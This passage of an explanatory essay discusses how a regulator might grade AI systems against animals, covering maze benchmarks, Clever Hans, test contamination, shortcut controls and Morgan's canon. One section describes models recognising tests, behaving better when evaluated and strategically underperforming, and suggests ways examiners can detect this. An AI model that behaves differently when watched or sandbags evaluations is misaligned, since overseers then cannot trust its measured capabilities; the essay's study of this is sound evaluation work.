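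The agent then passes or fails on its points, so speed matters. Suppose the ball is worth 1 point, the time limit is 250 steps and the pass mark is 0.5. An agent loses 1/250 of a point per step, so it scores 0.6 if it takes 100 steps and 0.4 if it takes 150. The slower agent fails even if it went straight to the right place. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* that this kind of scoring can't distinguish slow, careful behaviour from fast, nearly random movement.

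Developers entered more than 60 agents in the competition. Most used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn points. Halfway through, the best agents scored around 40%. They did fairly well at navigating and at choosing between rewards, but much worse at tasks that required planning or keeping track of hidden objects.

### Agents against children

Voudouris and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks, four from each category, into an online game for children aged six to ten. They compared 52 children with 30 of the competition agents, after leaving out children and agents that did badly on the simplest tasks. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well in the first two categories, but the children did significantly better in the other eight.

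The table shows how the two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, ranked among the children. An agent at the 97th percentile did better than about 97% of them.

| Category | What the agent has to do | ironbar | Trrrrr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | 97th | 46th |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better reward | 38th | 72nd |
| 3. Obstacles | Get round walls, ramps and tunnels | 12th | 4th |
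| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching harmful areas | 79th | 75th |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | Work out where unseen food must be | 33rd | 48th |
| 6. Generalisation | Repeat earlier tasks with new colours and shapes | 1st | 18th |
| 7. Internal models | Keep going when the lights go out | 62nd | 74th |
| 8. Object permanence | Find food that has moved out of sight | 25th | 0th |
| 9. Numerosity | Choose the larger amount of food | 11th | 11th |
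| 10. Causal reasoning | Use blocks to get at food | 32nd | 21st |
| **Overall** | | **22nd** | **22nd** |

Both agents earned about 49% of the points but had different strengths. Some of their failures resemble those of animals. When food was visible behind a transparent barrier, both kept driving into the barrier, much as some animals in the cylinder test reach straight for the food and hit the plastic. Their success in the dark is harder to interpret, because the program sent them their exact speed as data, while the children had to read theirs off a display.

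The children also had twice as long for each task, could repeat the tutorial as often as they liked and could learn from one task to the next, which the agents couldn't. But the agents had practised far more beforehand (Trrrrr had trained for 70 million steps), so it is hard to say which side had the overall advantage. Age made little difference to the children's scores, while experience with joystick games seemed to matter more. The test was therefore partly measuring skill at video games, and a regulator couldn't have used it to define a "six-year-old level", let alone a rat level.

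The most useful result for a regulator comes from two virtual tasks in which the agent has to use a hook-shaped block to drag food out of a red area. Babies can solve a physical version, pulling a string to bring a reward closer, at about 42 weeks, and gorilla infants can do it at about 26 weeks. But most of the children in the study, who were at least six, did badly on the virtual tasks. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the controls made these tasks hard. The ball that the player controls can't pull, so the player has to reverse it into one end of the block or turn it away from the food and push, and the block is too big to see all at once. If a regulator had based the pass mark for the virtual tasks on the gorillas' results in the physical one, most of the children would have failed.

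### The effect of training

Later experiments show how much an agent's score depends on its training. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) updated the software in a second paper, *The Animal-AI Environment*, adding buttons, food dispensers and sign boards so that researchers could copy more kinds of experiment. They trained an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 25 million steps and let it practise on one version of every task in the test set. It would still have come 61st out of 64 in the competition, one place below an agent that moved at random. Trrrrr and ironbar, which came first and second, also used PPO, but their developers had customised it and designed their own training courses. Dreamer-v3, a newer algorithm, would have come 25th after the same training as the standard PPO agent.

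Practice on similar tasks can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Beyret and colleagues trained an agent on small mazes of one type until it solved 99% of them. It then solved 78% of slightly larger mazes, but only 41% of circular ones. A second agent, which had never seen a maze and had only practised getting round scattered walls, solved 64% of the small mazes and 39% of the circular ones. The first agent's lead therefore fell from 35 percentage points to 2 when the maze changed shape. Animal psychologists usually want to know what a subject does the first time it meets a particular type of maze, so they would treat practice on similar mazes as a flaw in the experiment.

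A rat hasn't practised on millions of mazes, but evolution has given it a body and habits that suit narrow passages. A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of maze experiments, though the model has never been in a maze. The examiner can't remove these differences but can record them.

### Language models at the controls

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro control the ball in the same 40 tasks the children had played. The models received pictures of the arena and replied with commands, such as to go forward ten units or turn 90 degrees. They completed some of the simplest tasks but few of the harder ones. The children did better in every category, although in some the models scored so low that comparison was difficult.

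The controls probably explain some of the failures. A model got no new picture until it had finished a set of commands, so if it turned all the way round it could miss food it passed halfway through the turn. The models often lined up almost correctly and then rolled just past the target. To save money, Mecattaf and colleagues allowed at most 30 sets of commands per task, whereas the children could keep moving until time ran out. Showing the models a worked example in the first three categories made little difference overall, but GPT-4o improved enough on the obstacle tasks to reach the lower end of the children's range. These models are now more than two years old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer ones.

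Newer models have done much better on rodent tests drawn as text. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) tested 13 models, including four Claude models and three GPT models, on nine tasks that neuroscientists give to rats and mice. The model sees a map made of typed characters, with "#" for walls, and can move forward, turn left or right, or stay still. It isn't told the goal and has to infer it from the rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with a reference figure of 78.9% for rodents. Two older Claude models and GPT-5.2-Codex also beat the rodent figure.

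No rodent took these tests, though a developer might present this as proof of rat-equivalence. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published experiments with different procedures and scoring, and describes them only as approximate reference points. Seven of the nine figures come from mice and two from rats, so 78.9% isn't the score of either species. Bugaud also drew each map in three ways and counted each model's best result, while the rodents got only one version of their mazes.

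A perfect score on a few trials may not show that a model outperforms an animal. In Bugaud's version of the radial arm maze, four of the eight arms hold food. Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, compared with an estimated 70% for rodents. But Bugaud gave the leading models only ten trials with each type of map, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

Turning a task into text can also change the ability it requires. In the real Morris water maze, a mouse swims until it finds a platform hidden under the water, then has to remember its location using landmarks around the pool. In Bugaud's version, the platform is a symbol on the map. A language model still has to discover that the symbol is the goal, but it doesn't have to remember a place it can't see. A simple route-finding program that heads for any visible goal marker succeeds every time.

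Bugaud also varied the settings for one small open model. It succeeded 57% of the time when it could see only its last move, but 27% when it could see the last ten. Making it choose 16 moves at once reduced the rate to 20%. These figures are rough because each rests on 15 trials per task, but the differences are large. Bugaud concludes that the scores describe a model together with its interface, not the model alone. A regulator could accept this if it were grading a finished product with a fixed interface. It would be harder to grade a model that thousands of companies build into their own products.

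### Mice in a matched arena

Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) came closer to giving animals and machines the same test in *Of Mice and Machines*. Eight thirsty mice crossed an arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot chased them and blasted them with air if it got close. A reinforcement learning program learned the task in a simulated copy of the arena, where speeds matched the real ones and the program could detect the robot only when it was in view. The mice reached the water without being caught in 86% of runs, and the program in about 80%.

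The program would be close to mouse-equivalent if the grade depended only on success, but it behaved very differently from the mice. The mice visited 77% of the arena and the program visited 21%, and the places they went overlapped by only 20.9%. Mice kept close to the walls on about 70% of their routes and often waited near the entrance, while the program went directly to the water and never followed the walls. After one blast of air, a mouse avoided the robot from then on, but the program usually needed several.

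Some of this difference may reflect motivation. In the simulation, the program gained 1 point for reaching the water and lost 1 for being caught. When Han and colleagues made the program treat bad experiences as 200 times worse, it began exploring more and following the walls. With a further change that made it wary of uncertain outcomes, the overlap rose to 86.1%. An examiner can therefore change how cautious a machine is by editing a number, but can only guess which number would match how a mouse weighs a drink against a blast of air. When Han and colleagues put a language model in control of the simulated mouse, it took risks much as the original program had.

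Other researchers have tried to match the machine's senses to the animal's. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) describes the Mouse vs. AI competition, in which agents searched for a target using greyscale images of 86 by 155 pixels. The organisers chose this resolution to approximate the eyesight of mice in the corresponding experiments. An agent with a sharper camera might have found the target more easily without being any better at searching.

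### What a rat-equivalent score would need

A regulator would first need to test enough rats. Suppose individual scores on a 100-point test have a standard deviation of 15, as in the earlier invented example. Eight animals, the number in the mouse experiment, would give an average with a margin of error of about 12.5 points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 37 animals. If the test is pass or fail and about 80% of rats pass, the regulator would need about 60 rats to estimate the pass rate to within 10 percentage points. These numbers apply to each strain and upbringing the regulator wants to cover, and the rats should come from several laboratories, in case one laboratory's handling affects the results.

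The rats and the machines would then need matched tasks, with equivalent information, time limits and pass marks. If the examiner tries three interfaces and keeps the machine's best score, the rats should get three versions of the apparatus too. Both should get the same number of practice trials, counted from their first encounter with the task, and the examiner should record what they had done before. The examiner could report scores from the first trial and after practice, since a machine that starts well may have been trained on something similar. The resulting grade would be narrow, for example "scores like this strain of rat after 40 trials in this maze", but an inspector could check it.

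Researchers have already produced large amounts of matched data for people and AI models. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format that gives people and models closely matched instructions, materials and answer choices. It tested 50 models, the newest from April 2026, and measured how well each model's average answers predicted people's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best models scored 0.59 on text experiments and 0.43 on video experiments. Half of the human participants predicted the other half with scores of 0.93 and 0.92 respectively. These scores measure resemblance to people, not ability, but a similar collection for rats would let a regulator compare models with rats on both.

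Researchers are also starting to give children and AI systems comparable tests. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based the tests in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* on a standard intelligence test for children, and report that leading agents often fail tasks that a child finds easy. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares children with models that can process images, and reports that an earlier project's comparisons were limited by problems with access to the data and test materials. To avoid similar problems with animal tests, a regulator would have to make sure that laboratories published each rat's results and a description of the exact apparatus.

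Very few comparable tests exist for rats and machines. None of the comparisons described here ran both on the same task, and the one that used live mice tested eight animals on one kind of task. The Animal-AI Environment's developers hope to test animals in it using joysticks, touchscreens or a real copy of the arena, but their published comparisons use children. Other researchers have had chimpanzees look for hidden fruit in a virtual world, which suggests the plan is workable for apes, although they didn't test any AI models there.

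Matched data would be easiest to collect for robots, because a small robot and a rat can run the same physical maze. The experimenter would still have to mask the smell of the food, because the rat could follow it and the robot probably couldn't.

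## Ruling out cues and shortcuts

A rat that follows the smell of food to the end of a maze gets full marks without remembering the route. This is an example of cueing, in which an unintended signal lets a subject answer correctly without having the ability being tested. An experimenter who thinks of the smell can easily mask it, but signals that nobody in the room knows about are much harder to control. In 1904, such signals led experienced educators to judge that a horse had reached about the same stage of development as a child of 13 or 14.

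### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse whose owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, exhibited him free of charge in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add two-fifths and a half, he tapped nine times and then ten, for nine-tenths. He also seemed to spell, tell the time, work out the day of the week for any date, and identify the note that spoiled a chord.

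Many people suspected a trick, although Hans also answered other questioners when von Osten was away. On 11 and 12 September 1904, a commission of 13 men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to look for one. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands while he questioned the horse, and the circus manager watched him as a whole. The commission reported that there were no tricks, and no unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". It left open whether Hans could think and asked for a proper investigation, although people often say it declared that he could.

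Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst did most of the experiments that autumn. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes giving the horse the same kinds of problem under two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which neither the questioner nor, as far as possible, anyone else present knew it. For sums in the second condition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. Pfungst mixed the two conditions together so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or moody horse.

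| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 41 of 42 (98%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

So Hans was getting the answers from people. To find out how, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he couldn't.

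An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how easily this experiment could have gone wrong. Hans kept straining to see around them, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. He recorded these tests as "undecided", and Hans answered 72% of them correctly. If Pfungst had counted them as tests where the view was blocked, Hans would have seemed to be right about half the time without seeing the questioner, and sight would have looked unimportant.

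Pfungst found the signals by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners, including Pfungst, made the same movements without knowing it.

Watching couldn't settle whether the jerk stopped the horse or the questioner moved because the horse had stopped. Observers with stopwatches found that the questioner's head usually moved first, but the results were mixed for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst got much better evidence by making the movements on purpose. When he bent forward without asking anything, Hans tapped. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. He got 14 for three plus four in the same way. When he leaned further forward partway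 through a count, Hans tapped faster in 31 of 34 tests. Von Osten bent lower when he expected a large number, which explained why Hans tapped large numbers faster. This had impressed visitors, who thought Hans hurried because he knew he had a long way to go.

Pfungst then took the horse's place in a laboratory. He tapped with his hand while 25 people, one at a time, concentrated on a number. All but two gave him the same kind of signal, a movement rarely as large as a millimetre. None of the 25 worked out what he was looking for.

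### Why honest experts missed it

The commission looked carefully, but for the wrong kind of signal. Its circus manager knew the signals that trainers use, but Hans was responding to different ones. Stumpf thought an unconscious whisper was more likely than a movement, because he couldn't believe that a horse would see a movement the circus manager had missed. Hans's success with strangers also seemed to rule out signals, since no stranger had learned any.

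Hans's admirers had explanations for his failures, too. If he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, they said he had lost respect for the questioner. If he got an easy sum wrong, they said he was being stubborn. Many of his answers were off by one because the questioner's head had moved a moment too early or too late, though these errors looked like a child's counting mistakes.

Mistimed movements probably also explain some of the cases in which Hans was right and the questioner was wrong. On 8 September, a count who thought it was the 7th asked Hans for the date, and Hans tapped eight times. Pfungst found records of only seven such cases, but he thought nothing had done more for the horse's reputation.

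Hans appeared to know only what people expected him to know. A zoologist named Schillings got no answers when he asked questions in French, until one day he asked for "deux" and, to his surprise, Hans tapped twice. Schillings then worked up through the French numbers until he reached 66, where he began to have doubts, and Hans failed.

So the grade of 13 or 14 years reflected the questioners' education. Hans could see movements that most people can't, which is a remarkable ability, but the questions about fractions and calendars weren't meant to measure it.

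### Keeping the answer from everyone present

Pfungst's main control is now known as blind testing, in which the people who run a test don't know the right answers. One series of his experiments shows how strict it has to be. He gave Hans 14 dates and asked for the day of the week. The questioner didn't know the answers, but the groom, who was standing nearby, knew four of them, and Hans got those four right.

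The commission may have made a similar mistake. Schillings gave Hans a number while von Osten was out of the courtyard. Then Schillings left, and von Osten came back and asked Hans to do a calculation with it. Instead of the answer, Hans usually tapped the original number, which von Osten had never heard. Pfungst suspected that Hans was responding to commission members who had heard the number and still had it in mind.

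### Taking the question away

Blind testing doesn't help when the cue is in the test materials. The experimenter can check for such a cue by leaving it in place and removing the information needed to work out the answer. A subject that still answers correctly must be using something other than that information.

In 1967, D. N. Farrer reported training three chimpanzees to choose the picture that matched a sample. They got more than 90% right, but they still chose correctly when Farrer stopped showing the sample. Each arrangement of pictures always had the same correct choice, and the chimpanzees had memorised it. *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who test language models should learn from animal research. A draft of the paper uses Farrer's chimpanzees as an example and gives the number of memorised patterns as 17, while an older account gives 24.

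The older account is *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey* (Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos, 1975). The researchers needed monkeys that could match pictures for research on the effects of radiation. They trained 21 monkeys on 40 problems, each with two options in a fixed arrangement, and then tested them without the samples, the pictures they were meant to match. Eleven had memorised the problems, while the other ten were matching. Both groups had needed about the same amount of training, so neither their scores nor their speed of learning would have distinguished them. Another monkey, trained on 200 problems with four options each, was 98% correct without the samples.

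The solution was to counterbalance the problems by showing each pair of pictures in four versions, with each picture correct and on each side equally often. The right answer to a given arrangement then depended on the sample, so memorising arrangements was useless. None of the 13 monkeys trained this way from the start, with the problems in random order, learned to choose without the sample.

The monkeys that had memorised the first set also switched to matching when Bruner and colleagues gave them 60 counterbalanced problems, and they became as accurate as the others. They could have learned matching all along but had no reason to while memorising worked. A subject that uses a shortcut may therefore still have the ability that the test failed to measure.

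A total score can also hide a mixture of memorising and guessing. A monkey that has memorised 14 of 40 two-option problems and guesses the rest will get about 27 right, which is convincingly above chance. Bruner and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the results for each problem.

An examiner can check whether a language model is using shortcuts by deleting the question and leaving only the answer options. If the model still picks the right option out of four 60% of the time, the correct options may be longer or more carefully worded than the others, or the model may have seen them before.

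### New problems and new cues

The other standard control is to test with new material, as Thomas required for class concepts. Katz, Wright and Bodily (2007), in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, set a strict version of this test, in which the new pictures must not resemble the training pictures and the animal should do as well with them as with the old ones. An animal that gets 90% with the old pictures and 70% with the new ones, where guessing would give 50%, may be following the rule some of the time or reacting to chance similarities between the pictures. Katz and colleagues consider this result inconclusive.

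Testing an animal on new pictures doesn't rule out a cue that the old pictures also contained. Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace faced this problem in 2000 when they studied whether macaques can judge the number of items in a picture. Four dots usually cover more of a picture than two, so a monkey could succeed by judging the total area of the dots. Keeping the total area the same would make each dot in the picture of four smaller, and the monkey could then judge dot size instead. So they also varied the size of the dots irregularly. The draft of *Position* explains that they used seven sets of pictures, each designed to rule out a way of succeeding without judging number.

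No single set could have ruled out every cue, because removing one tends to create another. A monkey that does well on all seven sets is probably using number, since only number gives the right answer in every set. Someone could still suggest another cue, and the experimenter would then need a new set to test it.

### Finding out whether a model has seen the test

Language models can memorise on a far larger scale than monkeys, because developers train them on a large share of the public internet. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close variants of them. Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her talk at a 2025 AI conference, that contamination seems to happen rather often. Tests from animal psychology are especially vulnerable, because journals have published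 their procedures, correct responses and typical mistakes for over a century.

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. Testers usually look for long runs of identical words, because short ones match by chance. The search can miss paraphrases and translations, and usually only the developer has the data needed to run it. A regulator with legal powers could require developers to run it and hand over the results.

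Test writers can also put a canary, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in every copy of the test. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, its training data almost certainly contained the string. A model that can't complete it may still have been trained on the questions, because people copy questions into web pages without the string.

Outsiders who can't see the training data have to look for signs of memorization in the model's output. They can give the model the first half of a test item and ask for the rest. If it reproduces the exact wording of an arbitrary story about a farmer with 37 goats, that story was almost certainly in its training data. If the developer shares the probabilities the model assigns to text, outsiders can also compare the test's published question order with shuffled orders. When the published order is arbitrary, a model that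 wasn't trained on the test should not assign it a much higher probability than the shuffled ones.

The most useful method for grading is probably to compare a model's scores on old and new questions. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of published maze problems and 72% of a set that examiners wrote after its training ended. The new problems might be harder, so the examiners should give both sets to people who have seen neither. If people do equally well on both, familiarity probably explains most of the model's 18-point gap.

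Even the 72% may overstate the model's ability. Mitchell borrows the term "approximate retrieval" from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati for when a model pieces together an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data. A model may solve a maze with a new shape by using a method that appears in many worked examples in that data. That may be acceptable if the grade is for solving mazes, since people also learn from examples. It is a bigger problem if the regulator wants to know how the system handles unfamiliar situations.

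### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also use a shortcut to solve a puzzle it has never seen. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to measure flexible reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set that Chollet had not published, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

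Mitchell and her colleagues tested whether models like o3 found the rules the puzzle designers intended. They used ConceptARC, a simpler collection in which each puzzle depends on one basic idea, such as inside and outside. They asked o3, two other leading reasoning models of the time and a group of people to complete the grids and state the rules in words. When the grid was right, the models gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, and people did so about 90% of the time. The models' other rules for these correct grids either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without using the intended idea.

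If a puzzle's intended rule is "keep the largest shape" and the largest shape in every grid happens to be brown, the wrong rule "keep the brown shape" also produces the right answer. The models may have had further shortcuts because they received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Yellow was 4 and brown was 9. People don't see brown as greater than yellow, but 9 is greater than 4, so a model could settle on "keep the shape with the highest number". The digits were supposed to be arbitrary labels, but Mitchell says this assumption didn't quite hold.

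The 30% figure calls for some caution because a model's explanation of its rule may not match what it did to produce the grid. People, too, may solve a puzzle and then describe the solution badly. A stronger test would use a new grid in which the largest shape is yellow and a small one is brown. The two rules then give different answers, so the examiner can see which one the model follows without relying on its explanation. Brannon and Terrace used the same logic in their experiments with dots.

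Mitchell and Martha Lewis used altered versions of another test in a similar way. In a typical question, "abc" changes to "abd", and the test-taker has to change "pqrs" in the same way. The usual answer is "pqrt", because the last letter moves on by one. A 2023 study had found that GPT-3 equalled or beat people on most tests of this general kind. Lewis and Mitchell made up new alphabets, some with the letters in a different order and others with symbols in place of letters. If the new alphabet has "m" straight after "s", the answer becomes "pqrm". People did about as well with the new alphabets as with the ordinary one, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models tested did substantially worse.

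This suggests that the models succeeded partly because they had encountered the ordinary alphabet so often. But an altered alphabet may also be harder for a model to search. A person can run a finger along the printed letters to find the one after "s", while a language model has to locate it in a string of tokens, which earlier models were bad at. An examiner could separate these explanations by first asking the model which letter follows a given one in the new alphabet. If it can't answer correctly, its mistakes on the puzzles are weak evidence about its ability to reason by analogy.

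These results all come from models that are now well behind the leading ones. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and o3 from 2025, and current models may well handle a reordered alphabet easily. A regulator should repeat both experiments on the system it is grading instead of assuming that the 30% figure still applies.

### Models that recognise a test

Animal researchers have rarely had to worry that a subject would know it was in an experiment and understand its purpose. A rat may notice that it is in a maze, but it presumably doesn't know that its performance is being measured. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI testing, and they may recognise a test from its format, its contrived characters or an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave. They may then behave differently from how they do in ordinary use.

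The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it records of conversations from both and ask which are which. In experiments published in 2025, leading models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Researchers also read the reasoning that models write before they answer, which for some models has included remarks that a situation looks like a test. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often this happens.

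Developers can also find patterns of activity inside a model that go with recognising a test, weaken them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In some experiments the models then behaved somewhat worse, so their good behaviour had probably depended partly on recognising the test.

A model's ability to recognise a test is a greater problem for tests of how it chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. A model that recognises a maze problem will usually still try to solve it. The main exception is strategic underperformance, in which a developer or a model deliberately keeps the score below its true level. A rule that attaches duties to high scores gives developers a motive to do this.

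Pfungst's method of producing the cue himself works here as well. An examiner can give a model the same task in three separate conversations: one with a note saying it is a test, one with a note saying it is real, and one with no note. If the model behaves differently, its behaviour depends on what it takes the situation to be, and the examiner should distrust the original result. If it behaves the same each time, it may not have believed the notes. Examiners can reduce this doubt by building tests from records of real use, which contain the spelling mistakes, missing files and half-explained requests that invented scenarios tend to lack.

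### Which controls work on software

Taking the question away and counterbalancing the answers both work for language models without changes. An examiner can remove the sample from a matching test, as Farrer did with his chimpanzees, to see whether the model still answers correctly. Katz and colleagues' standard for new material also applies, since a drop in accuracy from 90% to 70% is as hard to interpret in a model as in a pigeon.

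Blind testing has to take a different form for a model that reads only text, because it can't see anyone's head move but does read everything the examiner types. If an examiner asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, the model can raise its score by changing its answer whenever it gets that question. Hans had the same kind of help. When he made a mistake, people asked him how many units he had gone wrong by, and he could nearly always correct it. Examiners can prevent this by writing all the messages in advance and having a program send them, with the same follow-up questions after right and wrong answers. Anyone who marks the answers shouldn't know which came from the model and which from a comparison group.

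The examiner also has to be stricter about what counts as new. A picture is new to a laboratory pigeon if nobody has shown it to the bird, and the laboratory can usually confirm that from its records. For a model, the examiner has to consider everything in the training data and keep new items secret, because a later version may be trained on anything that reaches the internet. The developer may also keep the test conversations and train on those, so a regulator should either run the model on the regulator's own computers or get a binding promise from the developer not to train on the test items.

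Tests are much easier to repeat with software than with an animal. Hans remembered earlier sessions, so Pfungst had to mix his conditions carefully and could present each problem as new only once. An examiner can start a new conversation with a model for every trial, and a model with fixed weights and no saved notes will carry nothing over from the last one. The examiner still has to record the exact version and settings, because developers update their products and a model that picks words partly at random may answer the same question differently each time. Repeating each question many times shows how much the answers vary.

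Software also makes it easy to test thousands of variants of a problem, but this can create false confidence if the variants all allow the same shortcut. If a program drew a million pictures of dots that were all the same size, a model could get every answer right by measuring the total area of the dots rather than judging their number. Seven sets of pictures that each rule out a different shortcut would be better evidence than those million pictures.

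## Interpreting a pass or a failure

If a system passes a test after the examiner has kept the questions secret and removed every shortcut anyone can think of, the regulator knows that the system gets problems of this kind right. The draft rule also requires the regulator to infer that the system shares a capability with an animal. This inference is risky because very different processes can produce the same right answers. Animal psychologists have argued about such inferences since the 1890s, when the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a principle to stop them claiming too much.

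### Morgan's canon

Under Morgan's canon, nobody should attribute behaviour to a higher mental process if a lower one can explain it. A dog that opens a gate by lifting the latch with its head may understand latches, or it may have lifted the latch by accident once and repeated what worked. Under the canon, the second explanation is the default until someone rules it out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich argue that Morgan wanted the explanation that best fitted the observations and everything else researchers knew. They say he rejected simplicity as a way of choosing between explanations, although many people take his canon to mean that simpler explanations are better. On their reading, Morgan thought higher faculties had evolved from lower ones and would therefore be rarer, so when either could explain a behaviour, the lower one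 was more likely.

That reasoning depends on evolution, so it doesn't carry over to AI. A leading language model can apply "if and only if" rules, the top level of Thomas's ladder, but with fixed weights it can't get used to a noise across separate conversations, as a snail can. Such a model may be more likely to have the ability that is rare among animals. A regulator would need odds based on AI systems instead. For example, models memorise a lot of text, so memorisation is a likely explanation for a right answer until the examiner has tested for it.

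Philosophers also dispute what "lower" means. Researchers have used it to contrast the senses with concepts, reflexes with conscious thought, and associative learning (like that of Pavlov's dogs) with everything else. Some associative models can now reproduce abilities that psychologists used to contrast with association. Language models blur the line further, because developers train them largely by adjusting their weights to predict text, which sounds like a low process, but the trained models can prove theorems.

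An explanation that is clearly lower may not be simpler. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call considered two explanations for how chimpanzees behave in experiments on reading other minds. The chimpanzees may understand something about what others see or want, or they may have learned a separate rule for each situation. The rules are the lower explanation, but every new experiment requires a new rule, while a single ability would explain all the results. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that simplicity makes an explanation more plausible only under particular background assumptions, so a general preference for simplicity can't settle such cases.

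A psychologist who follows the canon will seldom credit an animal with an ability it lacks, but will more often miss an ability it has. A regulator who wrongly decides that a dangerous system is only repeating what worked before could do far more damage than one who orders extra tests for a harmless system. OpenAI restricted its work with Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof. A regulator could sensibly use the canon to describe a system but not to decide on precautions.

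### Seeing too much and seeing too little

Morgan's canon is partly a defence against anthropomorphism, which means attributing human mental traits to an animal or machine without sufficient evidence. The habit is so strong that when Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes in 1944, nearly everyone described the shapes as chasing or fighting each other. Mitchell points out in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a monkey that seems to be smiling happily is in fact terrified.

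Language models encourage the habit more than shapes or monkeys do, because until recently only people could hold a varied conversation. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the result "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They suggest that knowing one is talking to a program may not be enough to prevent it. Ordinary grammar may contribute, since "ChatGPT says" seems to describe a speaker with intentions. A regulator could reduce the problem by writing "the system produced a working plan" in its reports instead of "the system wanted to escape".

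The primatologist Frans de Waal named the opposite mistake "anthropodenial", the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that have them. It often comes from anthropocentrism, which treats human abilities, or the human way of doing a task, as the standard for all minds. A common version in arguments about AI is the claim that a language model is "just predicting the next word". That describes the model's output but not the calculations that produce it, which the examiner wants to know about.

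*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) calls the two errors "Artificial Mind Projection" and "Artificial Mind Blindness". It proposes avoiding the argument about minds by measuring tendencies, such as how easily a user can talk a system out of a right answer. This is a reasonable approach for a regulator, who would still have to decide what the measurements show.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has described a subtler mistake, "anthropofabulation", which combines anthropocentrism with an exaggerated idea of how clever people are. A tester who makes it compares an animal with an idealised person who reasons carefully from the evidence and is never distracted. The animal may then fail a standard that most people would fail too. Testers can avoid this mistake by giving people the same test.

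### Transitive inference in animals

Transitive inference, which researchers have tested in both animals and language models, shows all these difficulties. It means working out how two things are related from how each relates to a third. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rats, pigeons, monkeys and wasps have passed tests of it, and Colombo and Scarf report that most species tested have done so. Either logical reasoning is very common among animals or there is an easier way to pass the test.

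*Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* describes the usual procedure, which uses five items:

1. The experimenter teaches the animal four pairs. Choosing A over B earns food, as does choosing B over C, C over D, and D over E.
2. Training continues until the animal is right on each pair at least 80% or 85% of the time.
3. The experimenter then offers pairs the animal has never seen together, and stops rewarding right answers differently from wrong ones, so that the animal can't learn the answers during the test.
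4. The crucial pair is B and D. An animal that prefers B passes.

Three items would be too few because A would always earn food and C never would, so an animal could choose A without inferring anything. With five items, B and D each earn food in one pair and nothing in another, so the two seem equally rewarded.

B and D may not be equal in value, however. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* sets out one explanation, value transfer theory, in which some of the value of the correct item in each pair transfers to the other item. As an invented example, suppose A is worth 1 because it always earns food, C is worth 0.5 because it earns food half the time, and a tenth of the value transfers. B then gains 0.1 from A, and D gains 0.05 from C. This makes B worth more than D, so the animal chooses B without any reasoning.

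The animal's own choices can also separate the two. A is always right, so the animal soon stops choosing B when A is there and has few bad experiences with B. C is a less certain choice, so the animal keeps choosing D over C by mistake for longer.

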